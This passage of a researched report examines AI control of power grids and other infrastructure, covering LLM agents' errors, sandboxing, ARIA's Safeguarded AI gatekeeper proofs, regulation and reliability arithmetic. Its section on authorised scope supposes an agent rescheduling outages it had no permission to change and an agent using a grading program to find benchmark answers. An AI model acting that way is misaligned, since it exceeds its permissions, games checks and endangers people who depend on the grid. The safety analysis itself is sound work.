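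On the panel that Khuhro describes, PNNL's Alex Anderson said that language models refer to types of grid data that don't exist, and sometimes write a database query in a different language from the one they were told to use. His remedy is to have every tool share one standardised description of the grid. The agent then follows the steps a human operator would, and tests its recommendation by repeating the security calculation before showing it to anyone.

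### Speed, consistency and invented facts

Language-model agents are far too slow for the fastest events on a grid. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of the last link to France. Grid Studio, the fastest system that Huang and colleagues tested, would have finished one simple study in that time. It could have run about 40 such studies in the ten minutes before the final voltage rise, if somebody had given it the relay settings that Red Eléctrica lacked. Todd Hay of PNNL points out that people are also too slow for some new problems, because a data centre's demand can change within tens of milliseconds. Ordinary automatic controls have to handle these changes, though an agent could help engineers choose the controls' settings beforehand.

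Agents may also give different answers to nearly the same question. In the search for double failures, GPT-5.5's share of the worst cases had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight versions of the grid. The simple script's was about 2 points, so the versions were much alike. *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) addresses this with an agent for studying local networks that picks one of three fixed procedures, such as finding the best places for capacitors. Ordinary code then carries out the steps in the same order every time. This makes the work repeatable but gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a language model.

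Engineers can limit invented numbers fairly well by requiring every figure to come from a solver. Grid-Mind, for instance, always sends questions about a site's capacity to its search tool and adds a warning if a reply contains numbers that no tool produced. An agent's choice of the wrong study is harder to detect, because every number in the report is still a correct result of that study.

The strongest argument for expecting fast progress is that the remaining errors look fixable. Better tools and instructions raised one model's score from 85% to 99%, and few of the mistakes in these tests came from a lack of engineering knowledge. These results support using agents widely for studies that an engineer checks, but they are much weaker support for letting agents act on the grid themselves. In nearly all the tests, the agent gets a clean model of the grid and a clear question, which operators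 don't have when something goes wrong.

### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent can also do competent work on something it had no permission to change, and it can cause harm without access to a circuit breaker. If it can edit outage requests, it might move a repair to make the schedule tidier and leave a town depending on a single power line.

Instructions alone are not enough to keep an agent out of parts of a system it should not reach. Trashchenkov makes this point about benchmarks, where an agent with access to the grading program could use it to find the answers, and argues that the system itself must keep the two separate. Huang and colleagues ran each coding agent in a sealed environment whose only outside connection was to the model, and none fetched anything from outside. Grid-Orch is more restrictive, allowing the model to use only 36 defined tools and never to run its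 own code.

These precautions reduce what an agent can do. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, Power-Agent had ready-made grid tools but needed to write its own code in 503 of the 519 tasks. An agent that is not allowed to write code can do only what its tools support. Security rules can also limit the choice of model. Liu and colleagues note that control networks routinely block traffic to outside cloud services, so a company can use only models that run on its own computers. The three locally run models that Mylonas and colleagues tested all did far worse than GPT-5.5.

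For studies, a company can get most of the benefit by giving the agent a copy of the grid model and letting it write only to that copy and to its report. The agent can then try any switch in simulation. In a control room, the same restriction means a person has to carry out every recommendation, which is how the California agents already work.

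## Proving an automated controller safe: the Safeguarded AI programme and current rules

Limiting an agent to a copy of the grid model protects the grid but also prevents the agent from running it. Before software acts alone, the people responsible need grounds for trusting decisions that nobody will review. At Yokkaichi and in Google's data centres, that trust rested on trials and a record of good results. In 2024 ARIA, the British agency that funds SAGEflex, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to find out whether mathematical proof could provide stronger grounds for trust.

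### The limits of testing

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests can reveal faults but can't prove that none remain. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. Showing that the rate is below one per million miles with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure.

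By the same arithmetic, showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years. The software on the Yokkaichi column has been in use for longer than that. But a grid can go for decades without a day like 28 April 2025. The controller's presence can also change the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to automated cars and then drive more aggressively around them.

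### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, sets out the alternative. Experts, helped by AI, write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, including what they don't know about them. They also write a specification, which states in the model's terms which outcomes are unacceptable and how likely these may be. An AI then searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The proof has to show that

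P(the system becomes unsafe | C) ≤ p for every C in I

where C is one possible set of conditions, I is the set of all conditions that the model allows, and p is the highest acceptable probability. A test samples some of the conditions in I, while a proof covers all of them. It gives no protection in conditions outside I.

Specifications are hard to write well. Dalrymple's example requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This would be far too lenient for a controller that dispatches power plants, because doing nothing would soon cause a blackout, and the specification would ignore harm to anybody whom the blackout would also have hurt. It would be better to compare the controller with the dispatch software in use today. The specification also needs to state the period that the probability covers. If the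 chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a year is 58%.

An AI could easily make a mistake in a long proof, so the programme requires a certificate, which is extra information that lets a simple program check the result. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking it can be quick, and people can verify the checking program, so nobody has to trust the AI that did the searching. The solvers that schedule power plants already do something similar when they prove how close a schedule is to the lowest possible cost. Dalrymple lists records of such searches as a useful kind of certificate.

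ARIA calls the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. In its main version, the proof covers a complete controller before anyone deploys it. Another version, which is easier to show on a small example, checks each action while the controller runs.

### A gate for the water tank

Take the tank from the first section, with a level of 50, a minimum of 30 and a valve that can deliver up to 30 units an hour. Suppose that it can hold 100 units and that its engineers assume demand will be between 0 and 25 units in any hour. A gate then admits an inflow u only if

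30 ≤ 50 + u − d ≤ 100 for every demand d from 0 to 25

Only the highest and lowest demands matter. With a demand of 25, the level stays at or above 30 if u is at least 5. With no demand, it stays at or below 100 if u is at most 50, which is more than the valve can deliver. The gate therefore allows any inflow from 5 to 30. A learned controller can choose any value in that range, perhaps to use cheap electricity for pumping, and the engineers don't need to know how it chooses. The gate would reject an inflow of 2, because a demand of 25 would lower the level to 27.

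An action that is safe for an hour could still lead to a level from which no safe action exists. The engineers can rule this out by repeating the calculation for other levels.

| Level now | Lowest inflow admitted | Highest inflow admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | 5 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Every level from 30 to 100 has at least one admitted inflow, and every admitted inflow keeps the next level in that range. By induction, the tank stays within its limits as long as demand stays between 0 and 25, whichever controller proposes the inflows.

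For larger systems, which have too many states for a table, Dalrymple describes the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state after it. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous certificate shows that it can still reach a safe state. In the tank example, the backup could fill the tank to 55 and keep the valve closed above that level. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that this design works without access to the main controller's internal model.

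A gate blocks actions that could push a reading past a limit, whereas an interlock acts when the reading crosses it. BCOOLER's filter for cooling plants also blocked actions in advance, but it relied on predictions from neural networks whose errors had no proven bound.

If demand is actually 60, even the largest inflow leaves the tank at 20, well below the minimum. The guarantee fails because the model is wrong about demand, even though every step of the proof is correct.

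Widening the model's assumptions to allow for more uncertainty leaves the controller less freedom, and therefore less room to save money. If the engineers allow for any demand up to 60, the gate rejects every valve setting at a level of 50, because even a fully open valve isn't enough. The tank would have to start the hour with at least 60 units. No gate could keep the tank safe through several hours of demand at 60, since customers would draw water twice as fast as the valve supplies it. Similarly, if the gauge may be wrong by 10 units in either direction, the lowest inflow the gate admits at a reading of 50 rises from 5 to 15.

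### Can a proof cover a physical system?

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof establishes facts about symbols, not about the world. Applying a proof to the world requires an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and Dickson doubts that people can obtain either for the most concerning AI threats.

The blackout in Spain supports this objection. As far as anyone knows, the operators' N-1 calculations that morning were correct, but they left out the relays inside the power plants. A formal proof based on the same model would have left them out too, and would have given the same false assurance that the grid was safe.

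Dalrymple and colleagues reply that incomplete knowledge has not stopped other branches of engineering from giving quantitative assurances. They give the example of bridges. About 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably also helped, and engineers learned partly from the collapses which forces to include in their calculations. National blackouts do too much harm for a grid operator to learn from many of them, though it can learn some of the same lessons from simulators and near misses.

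To guard against omissions, the definition of a guaranteed safe system also requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, if feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. An engineer who doesn't know a relay's setting could then assume the worst setting the rules allow. This works only if the engineer knows the relay exists and its setting follows the rules, and some settings in Spain did not follow them.

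Another safeguard is to monitor whether the world still matches the model. In the tank example, demand of 60 units an hour is more than twice the assumed maximum, so a good flow meter would detect the problem almost at once. With the valve fully open, the engineers would have nearly 40 minutes to restrict customers' use before the level fell below 30. In Spain, the operators had less than half a minute once large plants began to disconnect. Monitoring restores safety only if a person or another device still has time to act and has a remedy that works when the model's assumptions no longer hold.

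Dalrymple looked for applications of the programme's method where the science is well understood, the measurements are adequate and small differences in starting conditions don't change the system's behaviour too much. Grids meet the first criterion because the equations of power flow are well known. They meet the second less well, as the missing relay data in Spain showed.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) offers a better defence for grids than the comparison with bridges. It argues that operators already rely on explicit limits and plans for the worst case, and that every such guarantee holds only relative to a model. A gate around a learned controller should therefore be judged against today's security calculations, which have the same weakness, rather than against perfect knowledge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) follows this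 reasoning. It separates a learned strategy from a shield that checks actions while the grid is running, and argues that this separation matters more than the choice of learning algorithm.

Even with a perfect model, people would still have to decide who writes the specification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. At Lake Mendocino, a proof could show that a release rule keeps flood risk below a stated level, but the farmers and towns would still have to agree on that level.

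### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA planned to answer the doubters with a working example. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to study possible uses in energy, transport, health care and other fields. In a second round, two to four teams would share more than £8 million to build products. ARIA hoped that an operator would be using one of these products in a critical physical system by 2028. The call excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable.

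Nine teams had received funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford led two of them, SAGEflex and a project on software that manages business processes.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, which would have given £18 million to a single institution. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities the institution was supposed to develop, such as helping to write models and find proofs, now seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had also expected that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants.

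ARIA next changed the applications part of the programme. It will not go ahead with the second round for physical systems, and the main focus will move to cybersecurity, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extending a few. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

ARIA again cites the pace of AI progress, but its reasoning here is different. The original plan assumed that developers might not release the most dangerous models openly, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use powerful AI. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann adds that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI that people use without a gatekeeper.

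ARIA's reasons concern timing and strategy, not a failed test of a gatekeeper on a power grid, so the cancellation is not evidence against the idea. But the planned demonstration, which could have provided evidence either way, will not take place as intended. The first reason also explains the cancelled machine-learning work better than the cancelled applications, because a gatekeeper for a grid should take less work to build if general models will soon be good at writing models and proofs.

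ARIA justifies its choice of cybersecurity by arguing, in its call for proposals, that the ways to attack a system purely by sending it data are limited and can in principle be described completely. A proof that the software can't leave its intended behaviour would therefore rule out such attacks. The argument doesn't cover attacks that deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. Software suits proof better than a river or a grid does, because its designers wrote the rules it follows. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by test teams, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

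Power grids and water systems could still benefit. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections these systems increasingly use. The firewall would protect a controller's instructions on their way to a valve, but it wouldn't show that the instructions were good.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's plan moves the £18 million to open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. The plan still lists power plant dispatch and water operations among possible later uses, and says there may be another call for applications in 2027.

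### What the grid and supply-chain teams produced

Teams in the first round were asked to gather requirements and data and to write test problems by hand, so the round was unlikely to produce a finished gatekeeper. SAGEflex's main published result, the GradMAP training method by Zhou and colleagues, reduces voltage violations but doesn't prove that none will occur. A gate that checked each battery's actions might have prevented the violations that remained in GradMAP's tests, at some further cost.

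A team led by the start-up HASH studied the supply of medicines and reports conducting more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. The team built a library of supply-chain processes and turned them into mathematical models with help from Oxford. Its report is useful mainly as groundwork, because planners have not written down much of the knowledge a model needs.

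A notebook by the research lab Ink & Switch, which draws on HASH's report, explains why a local specification would not be enough. In a pandemic, planners may have to decide which factories make which medicines while staff and refrigerated transport are short. A choice that makes sense for one factory can cause a shortage several steps down the supply chain. A gate would therefore have to model the whole chain, including companies that may not share their data.

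Neither team appears to have published a test of a gatekeeper on a working grid or supply chain. Researchers elsewhere are working on related designs. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), for example, proposes safety gates for AI agents on local grids with many small generators and batteries.

### What the rules require

Using AI in infrastructure does not legally require a proof of this kind. The most relevant official texts are joint guidance from American and allied cybersecurity agencies, the European Union's AI Act, and the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

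| Rules | Legal force | Effect on closed-loop use |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | Voluntary | Advises against leaving safety decisions to AI such as language models |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Allows it, if people can oversee and stop the system |
| NERC standards | Binding in the United States and much of Canada | Allow it, but some automatic schemes need approval first |

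The joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, covers the use of AI in computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It advises operators to consider whether they need AI at all, test it before use, keep people responsible for safety and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. The old rules that took over whenever BCOOLER failed are a good example of such a fallback. The guidance also warns that staff may lose the skills to run the plant without AI. Because it is voluntary, an operator can still go against its advice and let AI control equipment without human approval.

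The EU AI Act counts AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers must manage risks, document the design, record events automatically and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. People must be able to override and stop the system but don't have to approve each decision, so the Act doesn't prohibit closed-loop control. For infrastructure, makers assess their own compliance without an outside body. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for some systems.

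It is less clear which controllers the Act covers. Its definition of a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers people or property, which could describe software that dispatches power plants. But an explanatory passage describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function. That description fits a water pressure monitor, one of the Act's examples, but not dispatch software, because the grid can't run for long without it. On this narrower reading, a learned controller could run a large part of a grid without having to meet the high-risk duties, which would still apply to an AI alarm on the same grid.

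NERC's standards have no rules specific to AI. They require certified operators in the control rooms that balance supply and demand and keep the transmission grid secure, so a company could not run such a room with software alone. But the standards allow closed loops, including the two-second correction signal.

The closest existing rule to an approval requirement for automated control is NERC's standard for remedial action schemes. These schemes detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for instance by disconnecting a power plant or rearranging lines. Before the owner can put a new or functionally modified scheme into service, the regional reliability coordinator must review it, and the owner must resolve any problems the coordinator finds. Planners then re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years. A learned controller that switched lines automatically might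 well come under this standard, although it would respond to so many combinations of readings that the word "predetermined" fits it poorly. A checked proof could give reviewers useful evidence about such a controller, provided they also examined the model the proof relies on.

Learned controllers also make it unclear what counts as a modification. BCOOLER retrained every night, and a reliability coordinator could not realistically review a new scheme each day. The AI Act partly addresses this by exempting changes from a new assessment if the maker planned and documented them in the original one. A fixed gate would be more practical, because the owner could retrain the controller as often as necessary while reviewers checked only the gate and the assumptions in its model.

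Separate engineering standards are stricter about protective equipment. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical limits on how often a protective function may fail. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at the three strictest of its four safety levels. The UK government is still consulting on AI in the energy system, and says in a call for evidence that it wants promising trials to lead to practical results while protecting security, resilience and fairness.

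## What the cases have in common and how far they are from whole-system management

The binding rules allow software to run equipment in a closed loop, but few of the systems described so far do this. Those that do either follow a simple formula or perform a small, well-defined task. The table gives one example from each of the eight technical cases.

| Case | What it controls | Time scale | Who set the goal | Advisory or closed loop | Fallback | Evidence |
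|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building cooling (BCOOLER) | Twelve set points | 5 minutes | Developers, with limits from facility managers | Closed loop | The old rules, automatically | Alternating-day tests at two sites, run by the developers |
| Distillation column at Yokkaichi | Two valves | Minutes | Plant staff and Yokogawa | Closed loop | Operators and ordinary control | Over four years of use, but only company figures |
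| Power plant dispatch at PJM | Output of power plants | 2 seconds to a day | Market and reliability rules | Closed loop every 2 seconds, advisory every 5 minutes | Dispatchers | Years of daily use, public rules, an independent monitor |
| Voltage control in Spain, 2025 | Reactive power | Milliseconds to minutes | Grid rules and plant owners | Local closed loops, with reactors switched by hand | Relays and load shedding, which raised the voltage further | Official investigation |
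| Substation switching at TenneT | Substation arrangements | Hours to a day | Operators and developers | Advisory | The normal arrangement, or redispatch | Developers' reports |
| Home batteries in California | Charging and discharging | Hours | The utility and Sunrun | Apparently closed loop | None described | Outside evaluation, published by the company |
| Lake Mendocino | Water releases | Days to a season | Public agencies | Advisory | The rule curve | Two winters of trials, plus simulations |
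| Outage review in California | Nothing directly | A day ahead | The grid operator | Advisory | Human reviewers | A vendor's account with no error rate |

BCOOLER and the Yokkaichi software each took over one task that people already knew how to do another way. Rawat finds the same pattern in business software. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, for instance, reinforcement learning estimates the long-run value of having a driver in a particular place, and a conventional solver uses these estimates to match drivers with passengers. Rawat puts the typical gain over a good existing system at one or two percent. Such successes are weak evidence that a learned controller could run a whole system, because the existing system still handles most of the operation.

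### Three kinds of gap

A capability can be absent because nobody has a method for it, even in simulation. A method may also work in simulation but lack a convincing test on real equipment. Or it may work on real equipment but go unused because of missing data, divided ownership, law or distrust. Research can supply a missing method and trials can test a simulated one, but getting a blocked method into use usually requires somebody to share data, change a rule or grant permission.

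Most learned controllers have only worked in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had tried it in a real building. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) cites two surveys, covering power grids, factories and other systems, that both concluded real-world deployment remained a major challenge.

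A trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, illustrates how much can change between the simulator and the equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with the factory's usual rules. Both ran a heating network with a boiler, a heat store and two engines that produce heat and electricity together. The simulation covered 90 days, and the live test lasted three days.

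| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Live, rules | Live, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation the learned controller cut costs by 18%. On the real network it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The simulator was fairly accurate, with gas and electricity totals within about 6% of the measured ones over two days. The small difference in live costs is weak evidence, because the test was short and the two controllers started with different amounts of stored heat. The temperature shortfall is harder to explain by these limits of the test.

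The simulator was only part of the problem. In simulation and on the real network, the learned controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second engine, so it didn't take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to their design, which gave the controller no forecasts.

### The seven requirements

PJM comes closest to knowing the state of its system, as it estimates flows and voltages across the whole grid about once a minute. In Spain, data on relays and rooftop solar systems was missing because it belonged to other people. In Darmstadt, three thermometers couldn't show exactly how much heat the heat store held, because the water inside forms layers of different temperatures.

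Each case has a forecast for its own time scale, such as 15 minutes for a cooling plant or several days for a river. These forecasts are useful, though all of them sometimes fail. Prediction is weakest for the fastest events on a grid. Even with hindsight, nobody has an accurate enough model of the voltage rise in Spain, and Albustami and Taha's method for predicting which relays will act has worked only in simulation.

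In cooling and dispatch, the goal can be expressed as one number and everything else as limits. Reservoir management has no such single goal, so people have to choose among the trade-offs that the software maps. Even a single owner has to weigh things that have no price. The Darmstadt team used the old rule-based controller as a reference when setting the weights for missed temperatures and frequent switching. This was practical, but it may have carried over priorities that nobody had deliberately chosen.

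Dispatch software stays within every limit written into it, as long as its model is accurate. Learned controllers such as BCOOLER and GradMAP's agents have no such guarantee, and Bloor and colleagues think providing one will take significant further research. Separate safety checks are more promising, but for grids they have only been tested in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tests one on a simulated grid with 59 lines, in runs of at most 200 steps. If each step represents five minutes, a run covers less than 17 hours of simulated time.

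PJM already coordinates power plants with many different owners, on timescales from two seconds to a day ahead, but its optimisation leaves out most voltage control. NESO found that no method yet handles overloads, voltage and stability together on a national scale. Learned coordination among many agents has had mixed results in simulation. Simpler methods already work for home batteries on real networks, but they need the owners' cooperation and data about the local wires.

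No case fully meets the requirement of coping with unfamiliar conditions, and no general method for doing so exists. Disagreement among BCOOLER's ten networks is a useful warning, but all ten can agree on a wrong prediction if something important has changed and no sensor measures it. The software at Yokkaichi has coped with varied weather. No one has tested whether language-model agents could improvise in an emergency.

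The evidence needed before giving a controller authority depends on how much damage a mistake could do. Three months of alternating days between BCOOLER and the old rules was reasonable support for letting it run a chiller plant that could switch back to those rules at any moment. No learned controller has evidence of similar quality for a grid, where a comparable mistake could cut off power to millions of people.

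### A checklist from 2019

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester's *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists nine obstacles to moving reinforcement learning from research into practice. They believed an algorithm that overcame all nine would be useful for a vast number of real problems. The list is a good check on the seven requirements because it comes from people who were trying to build such systems.

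| Challenge | Progress by 2026 | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from stored records | A controller trained this way ran data-centre cooling for 2,000 hours | Records made under fixed rules reveal little about other actions |
| Learning on live equipment from little data | BCOOLER learned from about 300 samples a day | Engineers had to choose its inputs and write some rules by hand |
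| Many measurements and possible actions | A thousand agents trained together in simulation | Learned switching failed on a larger simulated grid |
| Safety limits | Filters and fallbacks work on slow plants | Predictions can be wrong, so readings may still cross a limit |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Retraining can follow gradual change | Sudden changes and things nobody measures |
| Unclear or conflicting goals | Software can map trade-offs | People still have to agree on one |
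| Explaining decisions to operators | Operators at Yokkaichi got used to unfamiliar actions | They did so through experience more than explanation |
| Deciding fast enough | Largely solved for decisions minutes apart | Language-model agents are too slow for grid faults |
| Delayed effects | Adding recent readings helped on the water tanks | Decisions about storage may pay off days or months later |

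Only making routine decisions quickly looks close to solved, and recent papers don't claim more than that. Lademann and colleagues consider a similar list for their heating network and still find problems with hidden conditions, conflicting goals, delayed rewards and operator acceptance. *Gym4ReaL* notes that benchmarks still often neglect changing conditions and missing information. The two central challenges in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) are scarce data from experimentation and changing environments, although the paper mainly concerns systems that interact with people.

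An experiment by Rawat illustrates a problem with relying on stored records. In a simulated shop, a standard method ranked six discount policies using only past data. When the data came from a single policy that picked discounts at random, the ranking had practically no correlation with the true one (−0.04). With the same amount of data from seven different policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The random policy had tried every discount but kept the market in a narrow range of conditions, so its records held little information about what would happen under a different policy. Records from a plant that has always run the same way have the same limitation.

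The table also makes progress look better than it is, because its rows draw on different systems, while a real plant presents most of the challenges at once. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) trained two leading algorithms of the time on simulated robots and similar tasks. Both failed quickly when the tasks combined mild versions of several challenges. Newer algorithms may well do better, but the live result in Darmstadt suggests the combination is still difficult.

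### Reliability over a year

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and 105,120 a year. Call a decision wrong if it would do unacceptable harm unless something corrected it. If each decision has the same probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, then the chance of making n decisions without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate | Chance of a faultless day | Chance of a faultless year |
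|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.5% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.97% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.997% | 99% |

A controller that makes about 100,000 decisions a year and gets 99% of them right would almost never get through a week without an error. For a 99% chance of a faultless year, it could make only about one error in ten million decisions. Testing on one installation can't establish such a low rate, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million decisions without an error, or nearly 300 years of operation.

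The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that nothing catches an error and that one error is enough to cause harm. With a fallback, the first assumption no longer holds. If the controller makes one error in 10,000 decisions and the fallback misses one in 1,000 of those errors, the rate of uncaught errors is again one in ten million. Engineers can test both figures in a reasonable time if they can create realistic errors for the fallback to catch.

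In their 2019 paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a backup controller may exist but say that designers should not explicitly rely on it. The live cases did rely on fallbacks, which made it acceptable to run BCOOLER and the Darmstadt controller on real equipment. This seems reasonable where the fallback is a complete controller with a long record, as it was at those sites. The paper's caution applies more strongly to a grid, where the protective devices may themselves make matters worse.

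Slow systems also have time to recover from errors. Suppose a cooling plant is harmed only after three wrong decisions in a row. If errors are independent, the controller could be wrong about once in 220 decisions and still have a 99% chance of a year without harm. This is a far easier target than one error in ten million decisions.

But real errors are often not independent. A sensor that sticks for a day can spoil 288 decisions in a row, so the next decision doesn't correct the last one. If 1% of a year's decisions are wrong and they all fall on the same few days, about 361 days are faultless, which is much better than the table suggests. But the remaining days are much worse, and a fallback that uses the same faulty sensor may not help. An independent sensor would therefore improve safety more than a small increase in the controller's average accuracy.

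Current research on certifying learned controllers works with much looser standards. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, propose a test for deciding whether to put a trained controller into service. It runs simulations concentrated near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and uses them to estimate the probability p̂ that the controller will fail. It then adds a margin q, calculated from its errors on about 500 other controllers, and approves the new one if

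p̂ + q ≤ 0.05

If p̂ alone is above 0.05, the test rejects the controller. In between, the result is inconclusive and a conventional controller stays in charge. The test can thus approve a controller that may fail in up to 5% of runs. In the paper-mill simulation a run lasts eight hours, so a mill working around the clock could have about 55 failed runs a year. A failed run is one with a low safety score, not necessarily an accident, and failures may be less frequent in ordinary operation because nearly a third of the simulated scenarios are deliberately difficult.

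Of the controllers the test approved, 4.4% did not meet even the 5% standard, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative method. When conditions differed by 30% from those assumed, the failure rate rose to 19.4%, and recalibrating the test reduced it to 9.2%. The test by Jang and colleagues is useful for filtering out weak controllers, but it falls far short of showing that software could run a grid unsupervised for a year.

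### What METR's time horizons measure

General AI models are improving quickly, and the best-known measure of this comes from METR, an organisation that tests what such models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The paper reports that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

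METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and got broadly similar results. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives horizons for 50% and 80% success on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

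Success rates of 50% and 80% are far below the standard for running a grid, but they can't be compared directly with that standard. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, a year of dispatch is a short task repeated 105,120 times. We can't tell from a model's 16-hour horizon whether it would make each of these decisions very reliably.

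METR's tests, with roughly 1,000 runs for each model, are also too small to detect rare errors. Even if a model succeeded in every run, this would show only that its error rate on such tasks was probably below 0.3%, which is 30,000 times one in ten million. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, which is plausible but untested at the levels that matter here.

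### Building controllers or running them

A general agent could build a numerical controller to make the five-minute decisions instead of making them itself. It could write the simulator, train or program the controller, search for cases in which the controller fails, and repeat until the results were good. Much of this is the kind of software work METR measures. An 80% success rate may be enough for this work, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time if tests catch the error before anyone installs the controller.

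This could remove some obstacles. Lademann and colleagues describe building and checking a good simulator as a substantial effort, and a new piece of equipment may mean revising the simulator and retraining the controller. An agent could do both after every change. It could also supervise a controller in operation. For example, it could check the maintenance records to see when a technician had recalibrated a thermometer, then correct a controller that had learned to compensate for the old error, as BCOOLER had.

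The argument depends on having good tests, because an agent may repeat its own mistakes. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Trying again, or giving the task to a second copy, would therefore help only with the rest. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of a program scoring it. Writing a controller for an old plant with incomplete drawings would be a messy task.

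Faster design also leaves much of the timetable unchanged. Testing a controller in all seasons takes a year, however quickly an agent wrote it. Nearly seven years passed between the first winter trial at Lake Mendocino and the approval of a new operating manual. Spain's new voltage service took most of a year to start, although it needed no new technology. In both places people had to agree on rules, payments or responsibility.

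Some of these delays would shrink if agents produced better evidence. A more accurate simulator could show an agency sooner what a new rule would do, and a checked proof could replace part of a long trial. Identical controllers can also collect data in parallel, so 300 similar cooling plants could log as many decisions in one year as one plant would in 300 years. The comparison works only if the plants are alike and don't share an untested weakness.

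General AI will therefore probably help first where one owner controls the equipment, the old controls can take over completely, and many similar plants exist. It should also speed up research on methods that grids lack, such as planning for voltage and line overloads together. But grid operators can only partly pool their experience, because each grid has its own lines, power plants and rules, and the conditions that most need testing are rare on all of them.
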